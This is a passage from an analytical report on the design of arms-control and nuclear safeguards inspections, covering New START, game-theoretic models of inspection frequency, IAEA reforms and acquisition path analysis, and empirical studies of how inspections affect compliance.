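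Under New START, the inspecting side gave 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, but named the base only after the team had landed. The host then had to restrict the movement of the weapons concerned until the inspectors arrived. Each base so had much less warning than the country as a whole, and missiles and bombers are hard to hide in a few hours. This seems a good model for an inspectorate that covers many sites in one country, because the host can prepare for the team's arrival without knowing which site to clean up.

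The quota of 18 consisted of ten inspections at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places with only non-deployed ones. It had the same weakness as any fixed annual number, though a side could use its remaining inspections at any of several bases. The two countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

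### What surprise costs

Avenhaus and Krieger cite a 2001 paper by Sanborn, who contrasted the intuitive appeal of random inspections with how hard they are to carry out and the burden they place on operators.

Much of the difficulty begins before the inspectors reach the site. If they need a visa for each trip, the application warns the state that they are coming. The Additional Protocol therefore obliges states to issue multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. Inspectors also have to live close enough to arrive at short notice, or wait in the country for a random draw that may not select any site. In the European Union, Euratom inspectors accompany most IAEA inspections, so both organisations have to keep the visit secret and have staff free on the same day.

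Visitors to a nuclear or chemical plant need safety instructions, protective equipment and an escort who knows the building. An operator that may receive a visit on any day has to keep such escorts available all year. An inspection at night or during a delicate operation may also be unsafe.

A violator can also use these legitimate reasons for a delay. Suppose the government in the earlier example, which gains 10 from an undetected violation and loses 40 from a detected one, would lose only 10 by refusing entry. If a visit is certain to find the violation, the government will turn the inspectors away. Its effective penalty then falls from 40 to 10, and the detection threshold rises from 20% to 50%. The penalty for refusing entry therefore limits how well unannounced visits deter violations.

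Treating every refusal as a violation would solve this problem but would also punish an honest operator that refused entry because of a chemical leak. A short maximum delay, agreed in advance, seems better. In the clean-up example, a two-hour delay at the gate reduced the chance of detection by only two percentage points, and two hours is enough time to find an escort.

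## More visits, longer visits or more sites

Travel, safety briefings and escorts cost about the same whether inspectors check ten seals or a hundred. An inspectorate with a fixed budget must therefore choose between a few long visits and many short ones, and decide how to divide them among its sites.

### A store with a hundred casks

Avenhaus and Krieger work through this choice for the spent-fuel stores next to European reactors. Each store holds 80 to 190 sealed casks, each with 19 fuel elements. They assume one element contains about 8 kg of plutonium, or one significant quantity, so a diverter needs to open only one cask. Inspectors can visit at the end of March, June or September, and the year-end stocktaking reveals any diversion they missed. Checking a seal takes about five minutes.

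Suppose the store has 100 sealed casks, one seal is broken, and inspectors check n seals chosen at random. The chance that their sample includes the broken seal is n/100. To detect it with probability 1−β, they have to check 100 × (1−β) seals, rounded up.

The inspectorate wants an expected detection time of no more than six months, even if the operator starts a violation on the date that delays detection the most. How good each visit has to be depends on how many there are.

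- With three visits, the operator does best to break the seal on 1 January. The violation then lasts three months for certain, three more if the March visit misses it, three more if the June visit does too, and another three if all the visits fail. The average is 3 × (1 + β + β² + β³) months, which equals six when β is about 0.54.
- With two visits, in March and June, β can be 0.5. A seal broken on 1 January then goes undetected for 3 + ½ × 3 + ¼ × 6 = 6 months on average. Starting right after either visit also gives the operator six months.
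- With one visit, β can be at most 1/6. The inspector goes in March with a probability of 40% and in June with a probability of 60%, and the operator again averages six months whether it starts in January, after March or after June.

| Visits | Seals per visit | Seals in total | Time in the store per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 84 | 7 hours |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 46 | 138 | 3 hours 50 minutes |

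Avenhaus and Krieger compare the plans by adding an overhead for each visit and a cost for each seal checked. If a visit costs €2,000 and a seal check €10, the three plans cost €2,840, €5,000 and €7,380. The single-visit plan needs the fewest trips and seal checks, so it is the cheapest whatever the prices.

### What can reverse the result

Avenhaus and Krieger estimate that paperwork and evaluation leave only two or three hours of a one-day visit for checking seals, so seven hours in the store would not fit into one day. They note that if inspectors have to stay overnight to check 84 seals, several shorter visits may be cheaper.

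If inspectors could spend five hours a day in the store, a single long visit would need one overnight stay, which two shorter visits would avoid. The shorter visits would be cheaper only if that night cost more than a second trip plus 16 more seal checks, which would require an expensive hotel or a very cheap trip.

A strict limit on hours per visit matters more. If an agreement allowed inspectors four hours in the store, only the plan with three visits would be possible. With three hours, none of the plans would work, because inspectors could check only 36 seals per visit, and even with three visits a violation would last almost seven months on average. The inspectorate would then need a second team or fewer seals. If it sealed casks together so that there were only 42 seals, inspectors making a single visit would have to check 35 of them, which would take just under three hours.

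The table also assumes that the operator chooses its starting date without seeing the visits. If it sees them, a single visit has to check all 100 seals to keep the average at six months. Two visits still need to check 50 each, so making one visit instead of two saves a trip but no longer reduces the total number of checks.

If the inspector can also choose any date, the expected detection time for visits the operator can see is

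12 / (1 + k(1−β)) months,

where k is the number of visits. Since 1−β is the share of seals checked per visit, k(1−β) is the total number of checks divided by 100. Six months therefore takes about 100 checks, however the inspector divides them. The plan with three visits needs 138 only because of the calendar. Its best dates would be the ends of February, April and June, but the store allows visits only at the end of a quarter.

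#### Three false items instead of one

In another example from the book, a diverter has to falsify three of 100 items, and the inspectorate wants an expected detection time of 2.9 months. The formula then requires the number of visits times the detection probability to be about 3.14. Because the probability cannot exceed 1, there must be at least four visits. Avenhaus and Krieger compare plans with four to seven visits.

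| Visits | Items per visit | Items in total | Cheapest if the overhead per visit equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 160 | more than 20 checks |
| 5 | 28 | 140 | 8 to 20 checks |
| 6 | 22 | 132 | 6 to 8 checks |
| 7 | 18 | 126 | fewer than 6 checks |

More visits now reduce the number of checks needed, because inspectors need to find only one of the three items and the first checks in a sample raise the detection probability more than the last ones. But the saving is small. At five minutes each, 20 checks take an hour and forty minutes, which is less than most inspectors would spend on the journey. Four visits would therefore usually take the least time, unless the inspectors are based near the plant.

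### Dividing visits between two sites

Suppose a state has two sites and is considering a single violation, which would take a month. If undetected, the violation would gain it 10 at site A or 4 at site B. The penalty for a detected violation is 20 at either site. Inspectors can visit one site a month and always find a violation at the site they visit. If they visit A with probability p, a violation there is worth 10 − 30p on average. If they instead visit B with probability p, a violation there is worth 4 − 24p.

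The state will choose whichever site offers more, so the inspector has to reduce the larger of the two values. The table compares the best division of each budget with an equal division.

| Months with a visit | Visits to A | Visits to B | State's gain at the better site | Its gain if both sites get equal visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 7 | 8.5 |
| 20% | 20% | 0% | 4 | 7 |
| 35% | 27% | 8% | 2 | 4.75 |
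| 50% | 33% | 17% | 0 | 2.5 |

With a small budget, all visits should go to A. Until inspectors visit A in 20% of months, a violation there is worth more to the state than the 4 it could gain at B with no inspections, so a visit to B would achieve nothing. With a larger budget, the inspector should keep both sites equally attractive, because the state would otherwise move its violation to the more attractive one. Visits in slightly more than 50% of months are then enough to deter violations at both. An equal division would require visits in 67% of months, a third more, because B would get as many visits as A but needs fewer.

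The quality of inspections also matters. If a visit to B had only a 50% chance of detecting a violation, B would need visits in 33% of months instead of 17%.

An inspector with the budget to visit in 60% of months can use the spare 10% wherever travel is cheap or a government has asked for more attention. The term "cone of deterrence", used earlier for visit dates, comes from Kilgour's 1992 article on selecting sites for on-site inspections in arms control. In this example, the cone would contain every division of visits that gives A at least 33% and B at least 17%.

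#### One full visit or two half visits

The inspector could also split its effort within a month and send a smaller team to each site. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Kilgour and Avenhaus, 2004) studies this option for two inspectees and inspections that can miss violations. If each additional hour of inspection raises the detection probability by less than the one before, the inspector should spread its effort over both inspectees. If each additional hour raises it by more, the inspector should pick one inspectee at random and spend all its effort there.

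In the example with three false items among 100, a sample of 28 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 14 has a 37% chance. An inspector who checks 28 items at one of two plants, chosen at random, therefore has a 32% chance of catching a violation at either plant. Checking 14 items at each plant raises this to 37%.

But if each visit has an overhead equal to ten checks, the budget that covers 28 checks at one plant covers only nine at each of two, and the chance of detection falls to 25%. Visiting one plant, chosen at random, is then better. This probably applies to most inspections that involve a long journey.

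### Sixteen stores and four visits

In their 2010 study for the European Commission, Avenhaus and Krieger reconstruct how Euratom and the IAEA set the number of unannounced visits to spent-fuel stores. Each state would receive the smallest number that gave every store at least a 20% chance of a visit each year. Avenhaus and Krieger found no justification for the 20% figure. Germany had 16 stores. Three visits to different stores would have given each store a 19% chance and four gave it 25%, so Germany received four. The other EU states without nuclear weapons had so few stores that one visit was enough.

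They also considered how to divide Germany's four visits. One option is to draw four of the 48 combinations of store and date at random, but this ignores incentives. Another is to assign visits to stores at random and then solve a separate timing game for each store, but this treats the store's operator as the opponent, although the state is the party to the treaty. A full analysis would have to compare 193,860 inspection plans with 48 possible violations, which they judged hardly feasible with standard methods.

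Avenhaus and Krieger (2013), in *Distributing inspections in space and time*, proposed a solution for a more regular version of the problem, and their 2020 book proves it. All sites are alike, the state starts one violation at one of them, and it sees every visit. Visits can take place on any date. For each visit, the inspector draws a site at random, with equal probabilities, and may draw the same site again. With N sites and k visits, the expected detection time is

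N / (N + k(1−β)) of a year.

For 16 stores and four perfect visits, this is 0.8 of a year, or 9.6 months, compared with 12 months for no visits. Only the ratio of visits to stores matters, so one visit among four stores gives the same time. To bring the time down to six months, the inspectorate needs as many visits as there are stores, and it can do this by visiting every store in the middle of the year.

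The inspectorate can announce the dates of its visits as long as it keeps the choice of stores secret. It should be willing to return to a store it has just visited. In the equilibrium, a state that waits for a visit before starting a violation always starts it at the store the inspectorate has just left. If the state were equally likely to choose any store, the inspectorate could shorten the violation by never visiting a store twice.

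The dates are less convincing. The four visits would be 18 days apart, from January to mid-March. Because most stores receive no visit, the model gives early dates, as it does when visits often miss violations. But the plan leaves every store unvisited for more than nine months and would suit only violations that the final stocktaking is certain to find.

#### Sites where inspections work less well

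The book also covers the case of a single visit when inspections are more likely to detect a violation at some sites than at others. The probability of visiting a site should be inversely proportional to the probability of detection there. Suppose that a visit always finds a violation at one site but finds it only 20% of the time at another. The inspector should visit the first with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 5/6, so that a violation at either site has a 1/6 chance of being detected.

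This breaks the 20% rule at the first store. The inspectorate could comply by making its inspections there worse, because the best visit probability would rise to exactly 20% if those inspections found only 80% of violations. So a minimum number of visits is a poor substitute for a minimum chance of detection.

All these models assume that a violation happens at one site. *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (2016) instead describes violations as paths by which a state could acquire a weapon or its materials. This can change where visits are most useful. If fuel from any of 16 stores had to pass through the same reprocessing plant, inspectors at that plant could cover all 16 paths, unless the state had built a second plant in secret.

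### Treating states alike

Under the 20% rule, a state with one store and one visit had that store inspected every year, while a German store had a 25% chance of inspection each year. Stores were therefore not treated equally, although the rule seems to offer the equal treatment that Gruemm defended with his airport comparison.

Under the 2013 solution, the penalty must exceed the gain made during the expected detection time to deter a violation. That time is six months for one store with one perfect visit, but 9.6 months for Germany's 16 stores with four such visits. Avenhaus and Krieger would have preferred to assume the same ratio of penalty to gain for every EU state and derive the number of visits from it. With a penalty just above six months' gain, Germany would have needed 16 visits.

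Avenhaus and Canty (2011), in *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*, look for an objective basis for dividing inspections among states under the NPT. They use a game with many players and focus on the conditions under which inspections deter violations. Their proposal treats states alike by assuming that they are equally tempted to violate the treaty.

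The problem changes when the inspector has to deter separate states rather than one state with two sites. Suppose that A and B are now states, with the same gains and penalties as before, and that the inspector can make visits in 35% of months. Dividing the visits so that violations are equally attractive would leave each state with a gain of 2, so both would violate. If the inspector instead made almost all its visits to A, it would deter A and only B would violate. Making violations equally attractive works for sites within one state because that state needs only one site to violate. Among separate states, it can be the worst way to divide visits when there are too few to deter them all.

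But an inspectorate that followed this advice would have to tell A that it expects A to gain more from cheating than B would. The IAEA has discussed the problem, and Avenhaus and Krieger report that some administrators wanted to avoid such judgements by setting detection probabilities alone. The statistician Carl Bennett remarked that these administrators were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem". Setting detection probabilities alone works for one state, where a detection probability can stand in for the ratio of gain to penalty, but not for several states with different incentives.

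Avenhaus and Kilgour conclude that rules fixed in advance for distributing inspections can be significantly inefficient. In the example with gains of 10 and 4, an equal division required a third more visits. The extra visits may be acceptable for an inspectorate that depends on the consent of the states it inspects, especially since its estimates of their gains could be wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to vary visits by the type and amount of material at a site, which inspectors can measure, and to apply the same scale to every state.

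## How the IAEA traded visits for information

Until the 1990s, the IAEA used a scale of this kind. The form of the nuclear material at a plant determined how quickly inspectors wanted to detect a diversion, and this *timeliness goal* determined how often they came. Sokolski lists the official goals:

- one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor
- three months for either material in spent fuel
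- one year for low-enriched uranium

The goals only roughly match the conversion times. A state needs 7–10 days to turn plutonium metal into weapon parts, so a monthly visit can meet the goal and still come almost three weeks too late. Sokolski concludes that timely detection of such a diversion is impossible, and he wants the agency to distinguish material it can safeguard from material it can only monitor.

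The agency turned the goals into instructions called the Safeguards Criteria, which specified what inspectors should check at each type of plant, how often and how thoroughly. Larrimore, the project's technical secretary, writes in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that the head of safeguards, who took office in 1987, started it to make inspections more consistent around the world. The criteria took effect in 1991.

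The criteria required similar visits to similar plants, regardless of country. Countries with many plants therefore received many visits, and Larrimore recalls that some felt over-inspected and pressed the agency to become more efficient. Other events in 1991 gave the agency a more serious reason to change.

### Iraq's secret programme

After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme for years. The trucks near Fallujah that June were carrying calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with magnets. Iraq had never declared the plants that used them.

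Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre where IAEA inspectors regularly checked reactor fuel. According to an IAEA article on the model agreement, inspectors could normally check a plant only at "strategic points" agreed with the state. At Tuwaitha, they had no routine right to look into buildings other than those holding the fuel.

Each visit to the declared fuel therefore had almost no chance of finding the calutrons, and doubling the number of visits would have barely helped.

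The IAEA still needed to inspect the declared fuel. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from this fuel for a bomb. Bombing stopped the work in January 1991. The inspections had covered only one of Iraq's two routes to a weapon.

In the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992), the agency's director general said the main aim of the reforms was to improve its ability to detect undeclared activities and gain access to them. Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's Board of Governors asked him to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct (IAEA 2013). A declaration is correct if the listed amounts are right, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Inspectors can't show that a declaration is complete by checking the listed plants more often.

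### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1995, the board approved a first set of new measures that existing agreements already allowed. Other measures required new legal authority, which the Additional Protocol of 1997 provided. Together, the reforms gave the agency three main sources of information about undeclared work.

Under the protocol, a state must also report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts or researching enrichment. It must describe every building on a nuclear site and report its uranium mines and its exports of specialised equipment. Analysts can compare these reports with each other and with satellite images, trade data and scientific papers. If one state reports selling equipment that the buyer has not declared, the agency can ask about the discrepancy.

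Inspectors use this wider access, called complementary access, to resolve such questions or to check that a site contains nothing undeclared. They do this rarely. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019* gives 149 complementary accesses among almost 3,000 verification activities that year, or about one in twenty.

Inspectors take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories analyse the particles of uranium or plutonium on it. The particles can reveal work that ended long before the visit. In 1992, samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared.

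In the models' terms, sampling lengthens the evidence window L. In the earlier example with two random visits a year, extending the window from 45 days to a year would raise the chance of a visit within it from 22% to about 87%, but inspectors would have to take the sample in the right building.

A state can refuse to sign the protocol. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in June 2025, and 144 of them also had a protocol in force.

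#### The broader conclusion

If a state has only the basic agreement, the IAEA can conclude each year, at most, that the state's *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state also has a protocol in force, the agency can eventually draw the *broader conclusion* that *all* the state's nuclear material did, provided an evaluation finds no sign of undeclared material or activities.

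The evaluation can take many years. The EU (2026) told the Board of Governors that the agency had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements in force. The agency also has to renew the conclusion every year, and could not do so for Ukraine in 2025 because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material.

Once it has drawn the broader conclusion, the agency can introduce *integrated safeguards*, which combine routine inspections with the wider information and access. It can then set longer timeliness goals for some material and replace scheduled visits with random ones at short notice or without notice.

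The reasoning is easiest to follow for spent fuel. A state that steals spent fuel can't make a weapon from it without a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. The three-month detection goal is set in case the state already has a secret plant. If the agency is confident that no such plant exists, it can assume the state would have to build one first, so detecting the theft within a year may be early enough.

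### What changed at German plants

Euratom inspectors were already visiting every nuclear plant in the EU when the IAEA began its own inspections there. Larrimore recalls that the two inspectorates came to compete. In 1992 they agreed to share equipment and data and to schedule inspections jointly. The later IAEA/EURATOM Partnership Approach adapted this arrangement to integrated safeguards.

In their 2010 study for the European Commission, Avenhaus and Krieger describe two types of German plant shortly before the change, along with the new plans.

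| Plant | IAEA visits before | IAEA visits planned |
|---|---|---|
| Store for spent fuel | A stocktaking and three interim visits a year | A stocktaking a year and a 20% chance of one random visit |
| Fuel factory at Lingen | A stocktaking a year and a visit every six to eight weeks | A stocktaking and one or two other visits a year |

For Germany's 16 stores, this would reduce the IAEA's interim visits from 48 a year to four. If each interim visit and stocktaking takes one day, the agency would spend 20 days a year at the stores instead of 64.

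The effect on detection time depends on whose visits are counted. If quarterly visits always find a broken seal, a violation lasts at most three months. Euratom planned to keep one interim visit a year to each store. If that visit came at mid-year, a violation would last at most six months. With the IAEA's four random visits alone, a violation lasts 9.6 months on average, even with the best dates.

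The lost visits probably matter less at Lingen, because the factory handles only low-enriched uranium, for which the timeliness goal was already a year. Avenhaus and Krieger also point out that an interim visit to a factory can reveal a suspicious discrepancy, but inspectors can confirm a diversion only at the annual stocktaking. At a store, they can follow up a broken seal immediately by checking the cask.

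Fewer visits also reduce radiation exposure. Checking a traditional metal seal requires a lifting platform to reach the top of a six-metre cask, and operators normally avoid entering the storage hall.

#### Cameras during the notice period

The random visits come with 24 hours' notice, which would normally give an operator time to hide something. Cameras at these stores are meant to prevent this. On arrival, the inspector reviews the recordings made since the announcement. Avenhaus and Krieger report that the IAEA gives short notice instead of arriving unannounced only where surveillance covers the notice period.

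The method fails if the cameras stop working. According to a 2005 internal IAEA audit that Sokolski cites, cameras had stopped working for more than 30 hours on 12 occasions in six years. An outage that long could hide everything that happened during the notice period. The agency learned of these outages only when inspectors collected the recordings, which they had to do every 90 days.

Reliability now seems much better. The 2025 IAEA report puts the availability of its surveillance systems, electronic seals and other monitoring equipment above 99.9%. That figure is the share of uses without a failure, so it doesn't show how long the failures lasted.

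#### Canada and Japan

The change initially meant more work for inspectors. Sokolski's slides show inspections at a light-water reactor falling from four a year to one, but staff requirements rising in the first years (for five years in Japan and Canada, for example) and an eventual cost saving of only 5%. The agency presumably needed many of the freed hours to evaluate the additional information.

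Equipment is replacing some of the remaining inspection work. Operators refuel Canada's CANDU reactors while they are running, so inspectors can't simply check the fuel during a shutdown. The IAEA has finished installing new cameras at one CANDU site and is still discussing equipment and funding for others. At seven Canadian facilities, inspectors can now use deep-learning software to review camera images much faster.

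Other treaty organisations have also relied on equipment. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. They found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. They recommend that a future AI treaty rely first on continuous monitoring, with on-site inspections as a backstop.

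#### A pragmatic number of visits

Avenhaus and Krieger write that the authorities chose "a pragmatic solution" for the new visit numbers because it had not been possible to estimate the payoffs that a model of deterrence needs. The 20% rule for spent-fuel stores may still be adequate, but nobody can say how large a penalty it relies on to deter violations.

### The agency's work today

In 2023, the IAEA carried out 3,136 verification activities at 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations, an average of 2.3 per location. These activities included inspections, checks of plant designs and complementary accesses. IAEA staff spent 14,302 days in the field. The regular safeguards budget was €162 million, and additional contributions came to €28 million. The regular budget works out to about €52,000 per activity, but it also covers laboratories, cameras and analysts in Vienna.

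The totals have changed little in recent years. The IAEA's *Nuclear Verification* gives 2,975 activities and 14,066 days for 2022, and there were also close to 3,000 activities in 2019. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports the latest figures, for 2025, from a video the agency showed at its safeguards symposium in November 2026.

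| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| States | 190 | 191 |
| Verification activities in the field | 3,136 | nearly 3,000 |
| Samples collected | 1,165 | nearly 1,000 |
| Seals verified | 26,000 | more than 24,000 |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,376 | nearly 1,400 |
| Commercial satellite images acquired | 1,768 | more than 2,800 |

The number of satellite images rose by almost 60% in two years, while field activities fell slightly. Lost access in Iran may explain some of that fall, since the agency could no longer verify the highly enriched uranium the country had declared. Satellite images can't replace those inspections, because they don't show how much uranium is in a container.

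The agency looks for alternatives to visits partly because its budget has grown more slowly than the amount of material it safeguards. According to Sokolski, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium under safeguards grew from 20 tonnes in 1984 to 420 tonnes in 2019. The verification budget grew from about $70 million to $160 million, so spending per tonne fell from $3.5 million to less than $0.4 million.

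### When fewer visits are enough

Suppose a state can either divert declared material or build a secret plant. As in earlier examples, it gains 10 from an undetected violation and loses 40 from a detected one, so it complies if the chance of detection is above 20% on each route. The detection probabilities in the table are invented.

| Inspection policy | Detection, declared route | Detection, secret route | Value of the state's better route |
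|---|---|---|---|
| Many visits, little information | 90% | 5% | 7.5 |
| Even more visits | 95% | 5% | 7.5 |
| Fewer visits, little information | 30% | 5% | 7.5 |
| Fewer visits, good information | 30% | 30% | −5 |
| Very few visits, good information | 15% | 30% | 2.5 |

In the first three rows, the state builds the secret plant however many visits the agency makes. If the agency gets better information in exchange for making fewer visits, and this lowers the chance of detection on the declared route from 90% to 30%, the state complies. If the agency cuts visits until that chance is only 15%, the state diverts declared material instead.

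So fewer visits are acceptable if the information raises the chance of finding a secret plant above the threshold and the remaining visits are enough to deter a diversion. Under the German plans, the remaining visits are enough only if the yearly stocktaking comes early enough to matter, which again depends on there being no secret reprocessing plant.

### Acquisition paths

The IAEA now tries to make this trade separately for each state. Under its *State-level concept*, it looks at a state's nuclear activities as a whole instead of applying the same criteria to one plant after another. The main tool is *acquisition path analysis*, in which analysts list the ways a state could obtain material for a weapon. The 2025 IAEA report describes the procedure for states with the broader conclusion:

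1. Analysts estimate how long each path would take. Experts from member states have defined a model secret plant with standard processing times, so that analysts use the same assumptions for every state.
2. They classify each path as near term (up to two years), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more).
3. They set a goal for how well inspections and other measures should cover each path. Shorter paths and those with more sensitive material or processes get higher goals.
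4. They set targets for detecting the individual steps of each path.
5. They choose the visits and other measures needed to meet these targets, and how often to use them.

Suppose the agency wants a 50% chance of detecting a path that starts with stolen spent fuel and continues in a secret reprocessing plant. Avenhaus and Krieger note that if two checks are independent, the chance that both miss a violation is the product of the chances that each misses it. If visits have a 20% chance of detecting the theft, the agency needs a 37.5% chance of finding the plant, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If visits have a 40% chance of detecting the theft, the agency needs only about a 17% chance of finding the plant.

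A path that uses secretly mined uranium and a secret enrichment plant has no declared material to check. Other information and complementary access then have to provide the whole 50%, however often inspectors visit the state's reactors.

The assumption of independence is optimistic, because a government that is good at hiding a reprocessing plant may also be good at covering up a theft. In the worst case, the visits would detect only thefts by states whose secret plants the analysts would have found anyway, and the combined chance of detection would be 37.5% instead of 50%.

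If the analysts miss the plant and the agency mistakenly draws the broader conclusion, only the 20% chance of detection from the visits remains. The agency may also have reduced those visits because it thought there was no plant.

By June 2025, the agency had used the revised procedure for 45 states. Almost all could expect the same number of visits as before or fewer, and a few needed slightly more. According to the report, this fitted the need to stay within existing resources. The targets may well be reasonable, but because the procedure had to fit the budget, it can't show by itself that the budget is large enough to deter violations.

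### Measuring the chance of finding a secret plant

Some parts of the detection probability are easy to measure, such as the chance that a sample of seals includes a broken one. The agency also tests its laboratories by comparing their results on similar samples.

No comparable test exists for finding a secret plant. The IAEA's report calls the results of its new procedure consistent and reproducible, which means different analysts should reach similar answers, but they could all still overestimate the chance of detection.

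Past cases are little help in estimating how likely the agency is to detect a secret programme. Larrimore counts five states whose compliance raised serious, fact-based concerns: Iraq, North Korea, South Africa, Libya and Iran. Even if the agency had found all five secret programmes on its own, its chance of missing the next one could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. In fact, Iraq's programme came to light after a war, and Libya gave up its programme after secret talks with the United States and Britain. The count also omits any programme that nobody has found.

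The agency could run blind exercises, in which one team inserts the kinds of trade records, images and publications that a secret plant might produce and a team of analysts looks for them. If the analysts found 10 of 20 invented plants, the true detection probability for such plants would probably lie between 27% and 73%. That range is wide, but it would rule out a figure of 5%. The exercises would not show how well analysts do against a government that hides its work in ways the exercise team hasn't thought of.

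For now, the detection targets for secret plants are based on judgement. The argument for integrated safeguards depends only on the weaker claim that the additional information raises the chance of detection from the very low level of 1991. This seems well supported, since inspectors can now ask about buildings they previously had no right to enter. The number of visits the agency can safely give up in return is much less certain.

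### The dispute over fairness and intelligence

Supporters of the new system argue that the old one put the most effort where it achieved the least. Larrimore defends the 1991 criteria against the charge that they were rigid, but accepts that they suited states that wanted to comply and were not enough for cases like Iraq. The EU supports both integrated safeguards and the State-level concept as ways to make inspections more effective and efficient.

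American auditors had called for improvements long before Iraq. In its 1981 testimony *Implementation of International Nuclear Safeguards*, the US General Accounting Office warned that the number of plants and the amount of material were growing quickly and that the IAEA needed more technical, political and financial support. In 2005, after the reforms, the renamed Government Accountability Office (GAO) judged that the agency had strengthened its safeguards but still had weaknesses to fix.

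Russia was the most prominent critic when member states debated the State-level concept between 2012 and 2014. It objected that the agency's staff had developed the concept without a clear mandate, and that judgements about a state as a whole could become political. It was particularly concerned about the use of intelligence from other governments. The IAEA's 2025 report lists Russia among the countries whose experts had supported work on the method, though this doesn't mean Russia has dropped its objections.

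Larrimore and his colleagues adopted a principle that reasonably answers the charge of unequal treatment. Under "differentiation without discrimination", states may receive different inspections if the same rules produce the differences. Path analysis follows this principle by comparing states' technical capabilities, so the agency doesn't need to guess which government is more tempted to cheat. But a state with the broader conclusion gets fewer visits than a similar state without it, and reaching that conclusion takes more judgement than counting reactors.

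Intelligence is harder to assess. It helped inspectors find Iraq's calutrons in 1991, but in 2003 the IAEA found that documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forged. In the models' terms, tips from governments can raise both the detection probability and the false alarm probability, and a rival government may have reasons to cause a false alarm. The agency should therefore investigate a tip before accusing a state.

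The most serious objection seems to be the loss of transparency. Under the old criteria, a government could compare the visits to two similar reactors and ask why one received more. The goals for covering acquisition paths are internal standards, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the agency has applied them equally. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued that member states should be able to track how the agency meets its obligations and spends their money, while the agency still protects confidential information (FDD 2017).

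In the theory of inspector leadership, announcing a detection probability above the threshold doesn't weaken deterrence, which is a reason to publish the goals. Outsiders could then compare the announced rates for visits to declared plants with the agency's record over several years. For secret plants, the agency could publish only a target, because it doesn't know how often it would find them.

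## What has been measured about inspections and compliance

No experiment could measure how well visits deter states, because too few states violate treaties. Suppose that one state in a hundred starts a secret weapons programme in a given decade, and that doubling the visits would halve that rate. A randomised experiment would need about 4,700 states in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but the IAEA has safeguards agreements with only 191. The count would also omit any programme that stayed secret.

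Factories, taxpayers and workplaces are numerous enough for such tests. The results can test the models' assumptions, such as the assumption that the inspectee knows how likely a visit is, but they can't supply a detection probability for a reactor.

### Penalties and bonuses in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets every payoff and can calculate the equilibrium exactly. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, states the general principle behind Tsebelis's result: each player's incentives affect only the other player's behaviour. Applied to four changes in the payoffs, the two-by-two game gives these predictions:

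| Change | Inspections | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier penalty that the inspector doesn't collect | Fewer | No change |
| Larger reward to the inspector for catching a violation | No change | Fewer |
| Heavier fine that the inspector collects | Fewer | Fewer |
| Bonus that the inspector pays when it finds compliance | Fewer | More |

The last row is the least intuitive. If an employer pays a bonus to any worker found working hard during an inspection, inspecting a diligent worker costs the employer the bonus as well as the inspection. The employer will therefore inspect only if shirking is common enough to make inspections worthwhile.

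*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) points out that many field studies had failed to confirm that heavier punishment reduces crime, which the first row could explain.

In two laboratory experiments by Rauhut and Junker, punishment deterred crime. They attribute this to the limits of people's strategic reasoning. A player who doesn't think through how inspectors will respond to a heavier penalty sees only the penalty, and steals less.

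*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) tested fines and bonuses. In each round, a worker chose high or low effort while an employer decided whether to inspect. Fines reduced shirking, as the theory predicts. Bonuses did not make people work harder, according to *Bankers, beware*, their briefing on the experiment. Employers and workers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses, although workers earned less than they did without fines.

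The result for bonuses is not evidence against the proposal, mentioned earlier, to pay everyone who has no criminal record. That payment doesn't depend on a visit, so it gives the inspector no reason to stay away.

The finding on punishment is more useful for treaties. It suggests that heavier penalties deter violations even when inspectors are free to make fewer visits, which treaty inspectorates mostly aren't. But laboratory subjects play for small sums and decide quickly, while governments have analysts and months to think, so governments may come closer to the equilibrium.

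### What a visit does to the place it visits

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8% to 51%). Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that the reduction in injuries seemed to last at least five years, the longest period studied.

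The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often demand better records, so a log can show more injuries after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. Levine gives the example of very large manufacturing plants in the late 1980s, whose reported injury rates more than doubled after the government fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Judging a treaty by the number of violations inspectors report has the same problem, because more visits can raise that number while the true number falls.

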